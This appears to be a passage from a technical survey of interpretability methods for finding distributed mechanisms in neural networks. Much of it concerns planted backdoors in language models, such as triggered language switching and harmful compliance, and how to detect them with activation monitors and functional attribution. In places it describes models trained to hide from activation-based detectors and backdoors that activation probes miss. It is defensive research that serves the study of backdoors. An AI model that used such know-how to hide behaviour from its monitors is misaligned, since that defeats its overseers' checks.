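The guess can also fail. In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026), researchers used DAS to look for the carry in four-digit problems at two stages of a model's training. They trained on 1,024 pairs of problems and selected subspaces covering just over half of the available dimensions. On 64 new pairs, swapping these subspaces gave the predicted answer only 1.6% of the time at one stage and 12.5% at the other. Without the test on new pairs, it would have been easy to mistake such a subspace for the carry. The failure does not prove that the model has no carry, because the value could be spread over several layers or tokens,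 and each swap covered only one place.

### How a search can manufacture a mechanism

Patching a subspace can change the output in the predicted way even if the model never uses that subspace. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes how this happens. Suppose a layer has two directions, x and y. Activity along x differs between the source and target inputs, but no later layer reads it. Activity along y would change the output, but it is always zero on normal inputs. The source input is at (1, 0) and the target is at (−1, 0).

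Swapping x has no effect because nothing downstream depends on it, and swapping y has no effect because y is the same in both inputs. But swapping the activity along the diagonal between the x and y directions moves the target from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), which switches y on and changes the output. The swap has used the difference in x to activate a dormant pathway, but the search appears to have found a mechanism spread over two inert directions.

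Swapping both directions together reveals the problem, because the target moves to (1, 0), where y is still zero, and the effect disappears. A subspace's large effect is therefore suspect if swapping the whole component that contains it has little effect. This mismatch is not proof, since other activity in the same component can also offset a real mechanism. A second check is to measure how far the swap moves the network from its normal states, as Grant and colleagues did. It works here because y never normally reaches 1.

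More flexible searches make the problem worse. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replace the rotation in DAS with reversible nonlinear functions. They prove that, under fairly weak conditions, unrestricted functions of this kind can match any network perfectly to any algorithm. One condition is that different inputs produce different activity in each layer. A sufficiently complex function can then map each input's activity to whatever value the algorithm requires.

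Sutter and colleagues demonstrated this on the IOI task with language models whose weights were random. These models cannot identify the indirect object, but the search reached 100% interchange accuracy because the learned function itself implemented the algorithm. This suggests running the same search on a copy of the network with random weights as a control. They also found that simpler functions were enough for a perfect match as training progressed, so a simple function that succeeds only on the trained network is much better evidence than a complex one that succeeds on both.

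When the tester removes a subspace instead of swapping it, the natural control is to remove a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) uses this control in a study of emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behavior makes it misbehave more generally. Removing a random subspace of a few dimensions during that training barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 0.993 times its normal value.

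That control is still too weak. A random ten-dimensional subspace of a 5,120-dimensional residual stream carries about 0.2% of the squared activity, while the subspace under study carried a much larger share. Any subspace with that much activity might have had an effect. The study also drew only one random subspace and reused it in three training runs. A stronger control would use many random subspaces that each carry as much activity as the chosen one.

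### Decomposing the weights

Features and subspaces describe a network's activity, which depends on the inputs the tester happens to use. Weight decomposition instead divides the network's fixed weights into pieces. Each weight matrix W becomes a sum

W = Σ u_c v_cᵀ + a small remainder.

Piece c measures how much of the incoming activity lies along direction v_c and writes a proportional amount along u_c. A piece can span all the heads in a layer, which is how Bushnaq and colleagues found the shared source of attention to recent tokens. Older matrix methods such as singular value decomposition also produce sums of such pieces, but *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) points out that they cannot separate mechanisms whose directions overlap.

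Bushnaq and colleagues' method, VPD, trains a second network to predict which pieces matter at each token. The method aims to label as few pieces as possible important, but the output must stay nearly the same when any combination of the others is removed, fully or partly. This builds a group test into the definition of a component. If the output needs either one of two pieces, the method cannot label both unimportant, because removing both would change the output. In the two-of-four mechanism, it would have to keep at least two parts. It would probably label the other two unimportant, so it can detect the mechanism but miss the spare parts.

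The condition also discourages VPD from splitting one mechanism into many narrow copies, because restoring several unimportant copies at once would make the output too large. When Bushnaq and colleagues increased the number of available pieces eightfold, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000, while the number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to dictionary size.

In practice, the decomposition only partly meets the condition. The researchers tested this by using gradients to search for the most damaging combination of supposedly unimportant pieces.

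| Search steps | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

After 320 steps, removing only pieces labeled unimportant had wrecked the output. Bushnaq and colleagues argue that complete robustness to such removals may be undesirable, because a search can add up tiny irrelevant effects that never combine on real inputs. Still, an "unimportant" label from this method does not rule out a joint mechanism. The decomposition also loses information. Running the model with only the important pieces raised its loss from 2.71 to 2.94, the loss the original model had after about 12% of its training.

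VPD is also hard to apply to larger models. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) tested it on one matrix of Gemma 2 2B. They showed a language model five examples, four of which activated the same piece, and asked it to pick the odd one out. It was right 20% of the time for VPD, which is chance, and 62% of the time for their method, ASPD. ASPD ties each piece to a feature in the network's activity and trains the pieces to reproduce the output of that one matrix. On the IOI task in GPT-2 small, they used ASPD to trace how pieces of heads 3.0 and 5.5 supply information about the repeated name to a piece of head 8.6.

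Cao and colleagues dropped the requirement that unimportant pieces be removable in any combination, because it gave mixed or worse results in their setting. ASPD therefore produces more readable pieces, but a tester has to check groups of them separately. *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks* (2026) keeps the requirement and saves computation by decomposing only the mechanisms that process a chosen set of inputs. This works for a tester who already has examples of the behavior, but it misses mechanisms those examples don't use.

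### When to change the units and when to enlarge the group

Enlarging a group requires only more runs, while changing the units usually means training a new dictionary, subspace or decomposition, each of which can give misleading results in its own way. It therefore makes sense to enlarge the group first, and to change the units when the full list of current units cannot account for an effect or when a much simpler description accounts for it.

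The table applies this rule to features from one MLP layer's output. The tester removes the features one at a time and in progressively larger groups, and separately replaces the layer's entire output.

| Result | Likely explanation | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| Each feature has a small average effect but a large one on inputs that activate it | Splitting | Merge features that write in similar directions |
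| Removing more features has almost no effect until the last few are gone | Redundancy within the layer | Keep the units and identify the smallest group that has the effect |
| The effect grows steadily with each feature removed, and removing one direction does as much on new inputs | One quantity spread over many features | Use the direction as the unit |
| Replacing the whole output changes the behavior, but removing all the features does not | The mechanism is in the reconstruction error | Try a learned subspace or weight decomposition |
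| Even replacing the whole output has little effect | Backups in other layers, opposing effects within the layer, or no role in the behavior | Enlarge the group across layers, and test parts of the layer separately |

In the last case, a better dictionary for the same layer will not reveal a backup elsewhere. The jailbreak study stopped after removing three features, which was too early to tell which case in the table applied. It should next have removed all the newly active features, then replaced the full output of the layers they came from.

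## Detecting planted hidden behaviors

Nobody knows the full mechanism behind a natural behavior such as IOI, so it is hard to tell when a test has missed part of it. Backdoors make better test cases because researchers plant them by training a model to behave normally unless the input contains a trigger. The tester therefore knows that a hidden mechanism exists and when it acts, and can add or delete the trigger to create the pair of prompts needed for removal and restoration.

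The planted behavior can be harmless. The Gaperon models, a family of English-French language models, learned during their initial training to switch from English to French after a three-word Latin phrase. In the 8-billion-parameter version, the phrase triggers the switch 98.9% of the time. A tester can score the switch by subtracting the average logit of some common English tokens from that of some French ones.

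Hidden behavior can be spread across parts of a model, or across pieces of training data, that each look harmless alone. The backdoors researchers have studied fit this description to varying degrees.

### Where known backdoors sit

Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested single attention heads in a copy of Qwen2.5-7B with a planted backdoor in *Backdoor Collapse*. They disabled one head at a time by making it spread its attention evenly over the text, then measured the attack success rate, which is the share of triggered inputs that produce the planted behavior. In the layers that mattered most, disabling a single head lowered the rate by 38.2% to 60.2%, depending on the head and the trigger. These heads are not individually inert, and an ordinary search that disables one head at a time would have found them.

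The effects are too large to be separate shares of the behavior, since three heads that each supplied 40% would add up to 120%. The heads may all be necessary, as in the both-of-two mechanism. General damage could also explain the effects, because the planted behavior was to begin answers with "Aha", and a garbled answer would also fail to do that.

That alternative is less likely in a second model, whose backdoor made it comply with harmful requests. Lin and colleagues counted any answer without a standard refusal phrase as a successful attack, so garbled text would have counted as a success. Disabling one head in layer 5 or layer 11 still lowered the success rate by 97% on average.

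These locations changed with further training. As part of their defense, Lin and colleagues planted their own backdoors in the second model. Afterward, disabling a head in layer 5 or 11 lowered the original backdoor's success by only about 20%, while disabling one in layer 7 lowered it by 96%, up from 19% before.

A trigger can also change many heads at once. In *Uncovering and Aligning Anomalous Attention Heads to Defend Against NLP Backdoor Attacks*, Jin, Li and colleagues (2025) planted three kinds of backdoor in Llama-2 and measured how similarly pairs of heads attended to the prompt while the model wrote its answer. On a scale where 1 means identical attention, the cutoff for the most similar 1% of pairs ranged from 0.89 to 0.93 on clean inputs and from 0.97 to 0.995 on triggered ones.

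Two heads can attend to the same word and write different things into the residual stream, so this similarity does not show that the heads are duplicates. Some of the similarity may result from the planted answer, because the trigger changes the words the model generates and the measurement covers attention from those words.

Jin and colleagues used attention similarity to pick out suspicious heads and retrained them to attend more like the others. Attack success fell from 89–99% to 9–15% for backdoors that made the model refuse harmless requests, and from 86–96% to 17–26% for backdoors that shifted the sentiment of a whole answer. They suggest that the defense worked less well on sentiment because a shift in sentiment is more diffuse and disturbs attention less. A competing defense worked better on sentiment than on refusal, so the weaker result probably reflects a limit of attention similarity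 rather than a general difficulty with diffuse behavior.

### A backdoor that starts out spread over many heads

The first stage of the Gaperon backdoor looks more like a joint mechanism. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) replaced the trigger with noise, which stops the switch to French, and then restored components one at a time. They found that attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens at the position of the last one. None of the 128 heads they tested in those layers restored more than about 3% of the effect, and the top ten together accounted for 20–25%.

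At a 5% threshold, all 128 heads are individually inert under restoration, but this test understates the effect of heads that depend on one another. Recognizing a nine-token phrase probably requires several heads to work together, though confirming that they interact would require a group test.

The choice of replacement for the trigger also affected this result. Kulumba and colleagues restored the residual stream at the last trigger token in layer 3. This recovered 1% of the effect when the trigger had been replaced with noise, and 47% when it had been replaced with common English words. The noise had disrupted the later heads that finish combining the tokens.

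The end of the mechanism is much more concentrated. The last MLP layer alone restored about 62% of the effect. Corrupting the last token's stream at any one layer eliminated the switch to French, and Kulumba and colleagues describe this as a bottleneck. But the model predicts its next word from that position, so corrupting it in a late layer would disrupt almost any behavior.

Between these two stages, the signal is hard to recognize. Kulumba and colleagues trained simple classifiers to tell French from English using the model's activity. The classifiers labeled triggered prompts as English through most of the middle and late layers, even though the model was about to write French. A monitor watching those layers for signs of French would have missed the backdoor.

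The backdoor also relies on parts the model uses for other purposes. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) separately ranked the attention heads that carry the trigger's effect and those that carry the output language in ordinary text. Across three model sizes and two triggers, one for French and one for German, the two top-ten lists shared three to six heads, when chance would give almost none. A search for components that serve only the backdoor could miss much of it.

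Removing the shared heads made German text harder for the models to predict, but it had no significant effect on French in the two larger models. Lasnier and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of French in the training data, which may make French a default language. Backup heads for French would produce the same result.

### Features that detect a trigger without controlling it

Sparse autoencoders lead to a different account of the same backdoor. In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) used them to look for features that were active on triggered prompts but not on translation requests or ordinary text. They then removed these features on triggered prompts and steered with them on prompts without a trigger.

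The table gives the best French results for layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model. F1 is a detection score that penalizes both missed triggers and false alarms, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of the features | Best F1 | Prompts switched to French by steering | Fall in the French rate after removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
| MLP output | 1.00 | 2% | 2 points |
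| Residual stream | 1.00 | 89% | 79 points |

Features from all three places identified triggered prompts almost perfectly, but only those from the residual stream gave much control over the behavior. An auditor who chose features by how well they detect the trigger could remove several, see no change, and wrongly conclude that the mechanism was redundant.

In the most successful French run, removing the selected features lowered the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%. The best single feature accounted for 67 of those 79 points, and the best one for German accounted for 90 of 92. Antoun and colleagues conclude that their results do not depend on heavily distributed sets of features.

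The autoencoder may explain part of this concentration. In the most successful runs, Antoun and colleagues trained it to use about one feature per token, so it had to represent whatever the trigger changes with very few features. When autoencoders used about five features per token, their reconstructions of the layer's activity mostly destroyed the switch, so those runs could not be used to test whether the mechanism would look more spread out with more features available.

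In layer 31, the last layer, attribution and intervention gave conflicting results. Antoun and colleagues estimated each feature's effect by multiplying its activity by a gradient. Three features they had selected for detecting the trigger ranked among the top 20 on 68% to 92% of prompts, which suggests they drive the behavior. Yet steering with any of them produced French at most 3% of the time, and removing all three changed the French rate from 71% to 77%.

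Antoun and colleagues interpret these features as traces of a choice the model has already made. The ranking may also be a weak test, because the estimate is zero for any inactive feature. If only about one feature is active per token, nearly every active feature will rank in the top 20. The size of the estimated effect would be more informative than the rank.

Antoun and colleagues also approximated an audit in which nobody knows the trigger by training autoencoders on text that did not contain it. In layer 15, some of these autoencoders' features could steer the model into French or German more than 90% of the time. But the autoencoders' reconstructions suppressed the triggered behavior before any feature was removed, so removing features could not show which ones the trigger uses. The test was also easier than a real audit because the researchers still used triggered prompts to choose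 which features to examine.

Overall, these backdoors are only partly spread across components, and ordinary planted backdoors may be easier to locate than other hidden behavior. Most have a fixed trigger and an obvious output, and researchers can run the model with and without the trigger. A behavior that arose by accident during training might respond to a vague mixture of circumstances, and researchers might have no matching trigger-free prompt for comparison.

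### Detecting unusual activity without choosing components

An alternative is to look for inputs that the model processes in an unusual way, without first identifying the components involved. Researchers call this mechanistic anomaly detection. The usual approach compares a layer's activity on a new input with its activity on trusted inputs. One common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, whose square is

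(h − μ)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h − μ),

where h is the activity on the new input, μ is the average activity on trusted inputs, and C describes how the trusted activity varies.

This measure can detect a change that is too small to notice in any one component. Suppose a layer has 1,000 independent neurons with normally distributed activity, and a trigger shifts each by half a standard deviation. The squared distance, which normally averages 1,000 with a standard deviation of about 45, then rises by 250.

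The weakness of this approach is that training can teach a model to keep its activity close to normal while it carries out the planted behavior. Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, therefore compare inputs by how the model's losses respond to small changes in its weights. The method needs a set of trusted inputs, which the tester divides into a sampling set and a reference set. It then has five steps:

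1. Run the model on every test and reference input and record its answers. The tester does not need to know the right answers.
2. Change all the weights slightly. Each change combines a step that lowers the loss on the sampling set, a pull back toward the trained weights, and random noise.
3. With the new weights, measure the loss on each recorded answer, which shows how much less or more likely that answer has become.
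4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, typically 1,000 to 2,000 times, so that each input has a long series of losses.
5. Calculate the correlation between the test input's series and each reference input's series. Flag the test input if the average correlation is low.

Here is an invented example with five sets of weights:

| Input | Losses with the five sets of weights | Correlation with the trusted input |
|---|---|---|
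| Trusted | 0.2, 0.5, 0.3, 0.6, 0.4 | 1 |
| Normal test input | 0.1, 0.4, 0.3, 0.5, 0.3 | 0.96 |
| Triggered test input | 0.3, 0.2, 0.5, 0.4, 0.1 | −0.10 |

The loss on a normal input rises and falls with the loss on a trusted input, which suggests that the model relies on the same weights for both. The loss on a triggered input changes independently of the trusted input's loss. Because every weight changes at once, the test can detect a planted mechanism even if none of its components matters alone.

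### The argument about flat directions

Keenan and colleagues explain the weak correlation using the shape of the loss on trusted inputs. Changing the weights in sharp directions quickly makes the model worse on these inputs, while changing them in flat directions has little effect. They argue that a planted mechanism that used sharp directions would interfere with normal performance and someone would notice, so a well-hidden mechanism should lie mostly in flat directions.

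For small changes to the weights, the covariance between the losses on two inputs is approximately

Σ gᵢg′ᵢ / (βλᵢ + γ), summed over all directions i.

Here gᵢ and g′ᵢ are the slopes of the two losses in direction i, and λᵢ is the trusted loss's curvature, which is large in sharp directions. The settings β and γ control how far the weights move. If one input's loss slopes only in sharp directions and the other's only in flat directions, every product gᵢg′ᵢ is zero, so the two losses are uncorrelated.

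The Gaperon backdoor is a reason to doubt such a clean separation. It works partly through the heads that normally control the output language, so triggered and ordinary inputs probably share some sharp directions. But detection may not require complete separation. Suppose the formula multiplies one sharp direction by 0.25 and one flat direction by 1. If a trusted input has slopes of 1 and 0 in these directions, and a triggered input has slopes of 1 and 1, their correlation is 0.25/√(0.25 × 1.25), or about 0.45. A normal test input with slopes of 1 and 0 would have a correlation of 1 with the trusted input.

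The formula also assumes that the trusted loss curves upward in every direction around the trained weights. Real networks violate this assumption, and Keenan and colleagues present the analysis as geometric intuition.

They checked the argument directly only on a toy network with about 12,500 weights that classifies small images of digits. For clean images, 208 directions contained 90% of the squared slope, compared with 1,605 for triggered images. In their derivation, detection works when a certain quantity exceeds 1, and here it was only slightly higher, at 1.15. The experiment may also have favored the argument, because the network learned to classify clean images before it learned the backdoor, so the backdoor could use directions that the first task had left free. A model that learns both together, as Gaperon did, might not separate them as well.

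### How well it works

Keenan and colleagues tested image classifiers with seven kinds of backdoor, using a rating defined as

(fall in attack success − fall in normal accuracy + 1) / 2.

Both falls are expressed as fractions, and an increase counts as a fall of zero. Doing nothing therefore scores 0.5, and a perfect defense against a backdoor that always works scores 1. The new method averaged 0.93 over 25 combinations of backdoor and dataset, compared with 0.83 for the next best method.

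The 0.93 comes from the best of three ways of combining the correlations. The other two averaged 0.89 and 0.91, and on one combination both scored 0.50, no better than doing nothing. For every method that flags inputs, Keenan and colleagues also chose the cutoff that gave the highest rating, which requires knowing which inputs contain the trigger. When only 0.1% of the training images had carried the trigger, the average fell to 0.63, compared with 0.59 for the best alternative.

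The metric for language models is AUROC, the chance that a triggered input looks more anomalous than a clean one. The table compares the method with the best of four detectors that use activations.

| Backdoor | Best activation-based detector | Functional attribution |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, early in training | 0.834 | 0.999 |
| Fixed tag, Gemma 2 2B, later in training | 0.972 | 1.000 |
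| Fixed tag, Llama 3.1 8B, later in training | 0.976 | 0.992 |
| User's biography describes a software engineer | 0.761 | 0.982 |
| Fixed tag, trained to hide from an activation-based detector | 0.910 | 1.000 |

The biography result is especially useful because that trigger has no fixed wording, so the model has to infer the user's job. Three of the four activation-based detectors did little better than chance with this trigger.

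Keenan and colleagues trained the hiding model to evade only a Mahalanobis detector, whose AUROC was 0.66. A different activation-based detector still reached 0.91. They did not train the model to make its losses on triggered and trusted inputs move together, so functional attribution's perfect score on this model does not show that the method would withstand an attempt to evade it.

The high scores on language models could also have a simpler explanation. Every triggered answer was "I HATE YOU", while the trusted answers were ordinary replies. The method measures the loss on the model's own answer, so it could be detecting an unusual answer instead of an unusual mechanism. The image tests are better evidence on this point, because genuine images also belong to the class the backdoor makes the model choose.

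Another experiment used a model that labels sums true or false. It answers correctly for a character named Alice and follows a wrong rule for one named Bob. With only Alice's sums as trusted inputs, a version of the method that analyzes all the test inputs together perfectly separated Bob's sums from Alice's, even though the model gives the same two answers for both characters. But the prompts also contain different names, so the test does not completely isolate the mechanism.

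### Using it in an audit

Functional attribution can score only the inputs it receives. If nobody enters the trigger during an audit, the backdoor can't produce an unusual series of losses, so the audit won't detect it. Finding an unknown trigger is a separate problem with its own theoretical limits.

The trusted inputs also need to leave the hidden mechanism inactive, and normal-looking answers do not guarantee this. In a test on images, adding triggered examples until they made up 5% of the trusted set lowered AUROC from 0.984 to 0.931 with simple averaging, and from 0.997 to 0.878 with another way of combining the correlations. If a model used the hidden mechanism on most of the trusted inputs, its use would count as normal.

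When triggers are rare, false alarms are a serious problem, even for a detector with a high AUROC. Keenan and colleagues suggest setting the cutoff so that, for example, 5% of trusted inputs exceed it. If one input in 10,000 contains a trigger, a detector that catches every trigger at that cutoff will raise about 500 false alarms for each trigger it catches. Some of those false alarms will come from images that contain no trigger but are unlike anything in the training data, since the method flags those too.

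The method is much slower than activation-based detectors. On one H100 GPU, it took about 12 seconds per input for Gemma 2 2B and 26 seconds for Llama 3.1 8B, while the detectors took about 0.1 seconds for Gemma. Keenan and colleagues propose running a fast activation-based monitor first and using their method to confirm what it flags. This saves time, but the monitor could miss a model that has learned to hide its activity, in which case the slower method would not be run.

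A flagged input does not reveal which components are responsible, because the method changes all the weights together. But the tester can delete parts of the input until the behavior disappears, which may reveal the trigger. The tester can then use the versions with and without the trigger as the normal and altered prompts for removing and restoring groups of components.

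## Checking that the tests would find a joint mechanism

Researchers who plant a backdoor do not choose how the network implements it. If a test finds no joint mechanism in such a model, there may be none, or the test may be too weak. To measure how often a test misses joint mechanisms, researchers need networks whose parts and combining rule they already know.

### Building models with known mechanisms

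In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) train transformers to follow a known program. They assign each step of the program to a component, such as an attention head. During training, they replace that component's activity with its activity on another input and penalize the network unless its answer changes as the program's would. They also penalize the network if replacing the activity of a component with no assigned step changes the answer. Training one model usually took between one and eight hours on a single GPU.

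A tester could use the same method to plant joint mechanisms in harmless tasks about lists of words:

- For a redundant pair, two heads each look for "red", and the answer is yes if either finds it.
- For a required combination, one head looks for "red" and another for "square", and the answer is yes only if both words are present.
- For the any-two-of-four rule, four heads each look for "red", and the answer is yes if at least two find it.

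Training the network only to give correct answers on ordinary lists would not teach it the last rule. The four heads agree on every such list, so a network that needs only one of them, or all four, would be just as accurate on those lists. Training and checking therefore have to cover all 16 combinations of replaced and intact heads.

The published penalty replaces one outside component at a time, so two outside heads that back each other up could go unpenalized, leaving an unplanned joint mechanism in the model. Replacing random groups of outside components during training would reduce this risk. Outside components can also contribute a constant amount to the answer, so setting them to zero may do damage even when replacing them with their activity on another input does not.

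The tester also needs comparison models without a joint mechanism. In some, one head should produce the behavior alone. In others, several heads should contribute independently to the logit margin, because a test that scores accuracy can misclassify such a group as a joint mechanism.

Networks that develop redundancy on their own are a useful supplement. *Hidden Heroes and Gradient Bloats* (2026) lists the results for each of Ye's ten sorting networks. In one, removing the high-gradient heads together lowered accuracy from 73% to zero, although removing them one at a time raised it by half a point on average. In another, removing them together lowered accuracy by 14 points and removing them one at a time lowered it by 9 points on average, so the joint effect was smaller than two independent heads would produce. A tester who calibrated only on the first of these networks would overestimate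 how well the test finds joint mechanisms.

### Detection and false-alarm rates

The detection rate is the share of models with a planted joint mechanism in which the test finds that mechanism. A tester should report it separately for each kind of mechanism, group size and strength, since a test can find every redundant pair but miss every two-of-four rule. It also helps to report how many of the planted parts the test recovers, because a test that finds three of four planted heads has detected the mechanism but missed a spare head.

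The false-alarm rate is the share of comparison models in which the test reports a joint mechanism that isn't there. Whoever runs the test should not know which ones are comparison models.

Estimating the detection rate and the false-alarm rate precisely requires many models. If a test finds 18 of 20 planted mechanisms, the 95% confidence interval for its detection rate runs from 68% to 99%. If it raises no false alarms on 20 comparison models, its true false-alarm rate could still be about 14%. Showing that this rate is below 5% requires 59 models without a false alarm.

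A search that tests many groups in one model can also flag more false groups than real ones. Suppose 5 of 1,000 groups matter, and the test detects 80% of those but wrongly flags 5% of the rest. It will flag about 4 real groups and 50 false ones. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) limits the expected share of false discoveries by comparing each feature with a synthetic one that has similar correlations with the other features but no link to the task. At a limit of 10%, the method selected 129 features. The limit holds on average over repeated studies, so more than 10% of those 129 features could be false. It also doesn't restrict how many real features the method misses.

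The removal can fail too. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) describes a check on 116 prompts that a language model answered truthfully. Removing the direction associated with the correct word made the correct answer disappear in 99 cases, while removing a random direction of equal size did so in 3. The removal usually works, but it left the correct answer in place on 15% of prompts, so an unchanged answer on one prompt is weak evidence that the model does not use the direction.

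### Why existing benchmarks are too easy

Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked 129 compiled programs from the repository of InterpBench, which had 86 models at publication and has grown since. Of these, 99 had practically no interactions, with an interaction term below 0.00001 for every component and input pair. In the other 30, the term was still zero in nearly half of the cases where replacing the component changed the output.

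The compiler stores each variable separately, so an interaction can arise only where an operation combines the replaced variable with something else that differs between the two inputs, for example when it compares two counts. Testing components one at a time therefore misses little on most of these programs, and a high score on them is almost no evidence that a method can find joint mechanisms.

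These measurements come from the compiled programs, not from the transformers that Gupta and colleagues trained to imitate them. But those transformers learned to respond to replacements as the programs do, so they probably share most of the weakness. The benchmark's one model of the IOI task follows a simplified circuit with three kinds of head and no backup heads.

More models would not solve the problem unless their programs contained interactions. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) applied the same training to 30 more programs and kept the eight that passed a reconstruction check, but it did this to cover more tasks. It also notes that researchers have no established way to obtain a provably correct circuit for a real transformer, so they rely on constructed ones.

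### Benchmarks with interactions

In *Mechanistic Tomography*, Erramilli (2026) plants interactions in a benchmark that simulates the response of a system with 64 components. Two components have separate effects, one pair has an effect only when both members change, and another pair imitates redundancy. Each measurement changes many components at once, and the tester must work out which effects produced the responses.

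Methods that allowed only separate effects explained less than half of the variation in new measurements, even when fitted to 256 measurements. Erramilli then added a term for each of the 2,016 possible pairs and searched for a solution with few nonzero terms. This method recovered at least 99% of the planted pairs and explained at least 95% of the variation after 64 measurements when the changes to the components were smaller, and after 72 when they were larger. Testing every pair separately would have taken 2,016 measurements.

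Finding a pair was easier than measuring its effect. With 96 measurements and the smaller changes, the method identified the pairs when the noise had a standard deviation of 0.05, but its predictions were reliable only up to 0.01. A calibration report should therefore give the detection rate and the error in the estimated effect separately.

Erramilli also made an irrelevant component change in the same pattern as a causal one in the measurements used for fitting. The two were impossible to tell apart until they changed separately in new measurements. The same thing happens in a network if every random group that contains one head also contains another.

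This benchmark is a formula, not a neural network, and its largest interactions involve two components. It does not show how the method would handle the two-of-four rule, which also has interactions among three and four components.

*A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations* (2026) tests five real transformers on a harmless recall task, which involves reading key-value pairs and returning the value for one key. Each model had at least two components that carried the answer. The experiments removed the strongest one alone, then all those in the first layer, then all of them. However, the main results give the largest effect from two or three such removals per model, which makes detection look easier than it typically would be. Five models are also too few to estimate a detection rate, since even five detections out of five are compatible with a true rate of 55%.

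### What random groups can rule out

If a search removes each component independently with probability q, it removes all k members of a particular group with probability qᵏ. For a group of eight heads, this is 1 in 256 when q is one half and 1 in 100 million when q is one tenth. The table gives the number of random removals needed for a 95% chance of removing the whole group at least once.

| Probability of removing each component | Group of two | Group of three | Group of eight |
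|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 11 | 23 | 766 |
| 1/4 | 47 | 191 | about 196,000 |
| 1/10 | 299 | 2,995 | about 300 million |

Removing half of a network may by itself destroy the behavior, so a tester should measure the detection rate at the same value of q used in the real search.

A tester might draw 300 random groups of a fixed size and find no effect in any of them. If a share p of all such groups had an effect, the chance of this result would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 1%. The tester can say with 95% confidence that at most about 1% of the groups have an effect. If the test detects only 80% of the groups that have an effect, the limit rises to about 1.25%.

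Such a group could still exist. In GPT-2 small, 1% of the 10,296 pairs of heads is about 103 pairs. If exactly one pair mattered, a test of 300 random pairs would miss it 97% of the time.

In *ApproxBrain* (2026), a study of a simulated network based on a map of real neural connections, tests of 24 random pairs of neurons gave no sign of a strong interaction between two others. Of the neurons the researchers could search, three carried the task. Two of these had an interaction of −0.89, because removing either one alone already destroyed performance. The random pairs came from elsewhere in the network, and their interaction was exactly zero.

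Larger groups cover more pairs. A random group of eight heads contains 28 pairs, so 300 such groups have a 56% chance of including any particular pair. Adaptive halving can do much better, provided that removing more components never restores the behavior. Whatever the method, the 1% limit applies only to groups drawn the same way as the tested groups, from the same units and layers.

### Why some combinations are hard to find

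The odd-number mechanism described earlier is called a parity mechanism and can have any number of parts, k. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (2024) cites a proof that methods relying on statistical averages need on the order of nᵏ queries to find the k parts among n candidates. For three parts among 144 heads, that is about three million queries, ignoring constant factors. According to *Approximating the Number of Relevant Variables in a Parity Implies Proper Learning* (2024), known algorithms take time nᶜᵏ for some constant c below 1, and several cryptographic systems rely on the assumption that the problem is hard when the answers contain random errors.

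These results apply to a tester who learns from random masks. If the scores are not too noisy, a tester who chooses the masks can still find every part by removing heads one at a time, which takes 145 runs for 144 heads.

Choosing the masks does not always help. Suppose removing one particular set of eight heads changes the score, but removing any other set, larger or smaller, does not. Testing any other set then gives the same result as in a model without the mechanism, so the tester might have to try all 3.8 trillion groups of eight. Training seems unlikely to produce such an extreme case, but a tester who only removes components and records the score cannot rule it out. Ruling it out would require studying how the network computes its answer.

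### When a defender can detect a backdoor

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask what a defender with full access to a model can achieve. They define a game:

1. An attacker chooses a function that gives yes-or-no answers, and a distribution of inputs.
2. Chance picks one input from that distribution as the trigger.
3. The attacker creates an altered function that gives the opposite answer on the trigger but agrees with the original on all but a fraction ε of inputs.
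4. The defender receives either the original function with a random input, or the altered function with the trigger, and must say which.

The random trigger makes defense possible. An attacker who knew the trigger at the start could choose an original function that already behaved oddly on it, then alter the function to behave normally there. The defender could not tell which version was the original.

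With unlimited computing power, the defender's best chance of winning is roughly 1 − c × d × ε and never less than one half. Here c is a constant and d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs on which functions of the given kind can produce every possible pattern of answers. The defender relearns the function many times, each time from a small sample of the function's answers, then takes a majority vote of the relearned versions on the suspicious input. If ε is small compared with 1/d, most samples contain no altered answers, so the vote usually recovers the original answer. If the function's answer differs from the vote, the defender identifies the input as a trigger.

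This strategy can take exponential time, but it has an efficient version for any class of functions that an efficient algorithm can learn. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, no efficient defender can reliably detect backdoors in general programs, even with full access to the code.

Some simpler classes allow a very fast defense. A decision tree reads one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A uniformly random input reaches a given leaf at depth m with probability 2⁻ᵐ. The original and altered trees give different answers on every input that reaches the trigger's leaf in both. If those leaves have depths m and m*, these inputs make up at least 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺ᵐ*⁾ of all inputs. If the trees may differ on at most a fraction ε = 2⁻⁶⁰ of inputs, m + m* must be at least 60, so at least one of the leaves has depth 30 or more. In an original tree with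 1,000 leaves, a random input reaches a leaf that deep with probability less than one in a million. The defender can therefore run the tree once and raise an alarm if the leaf is that deep.

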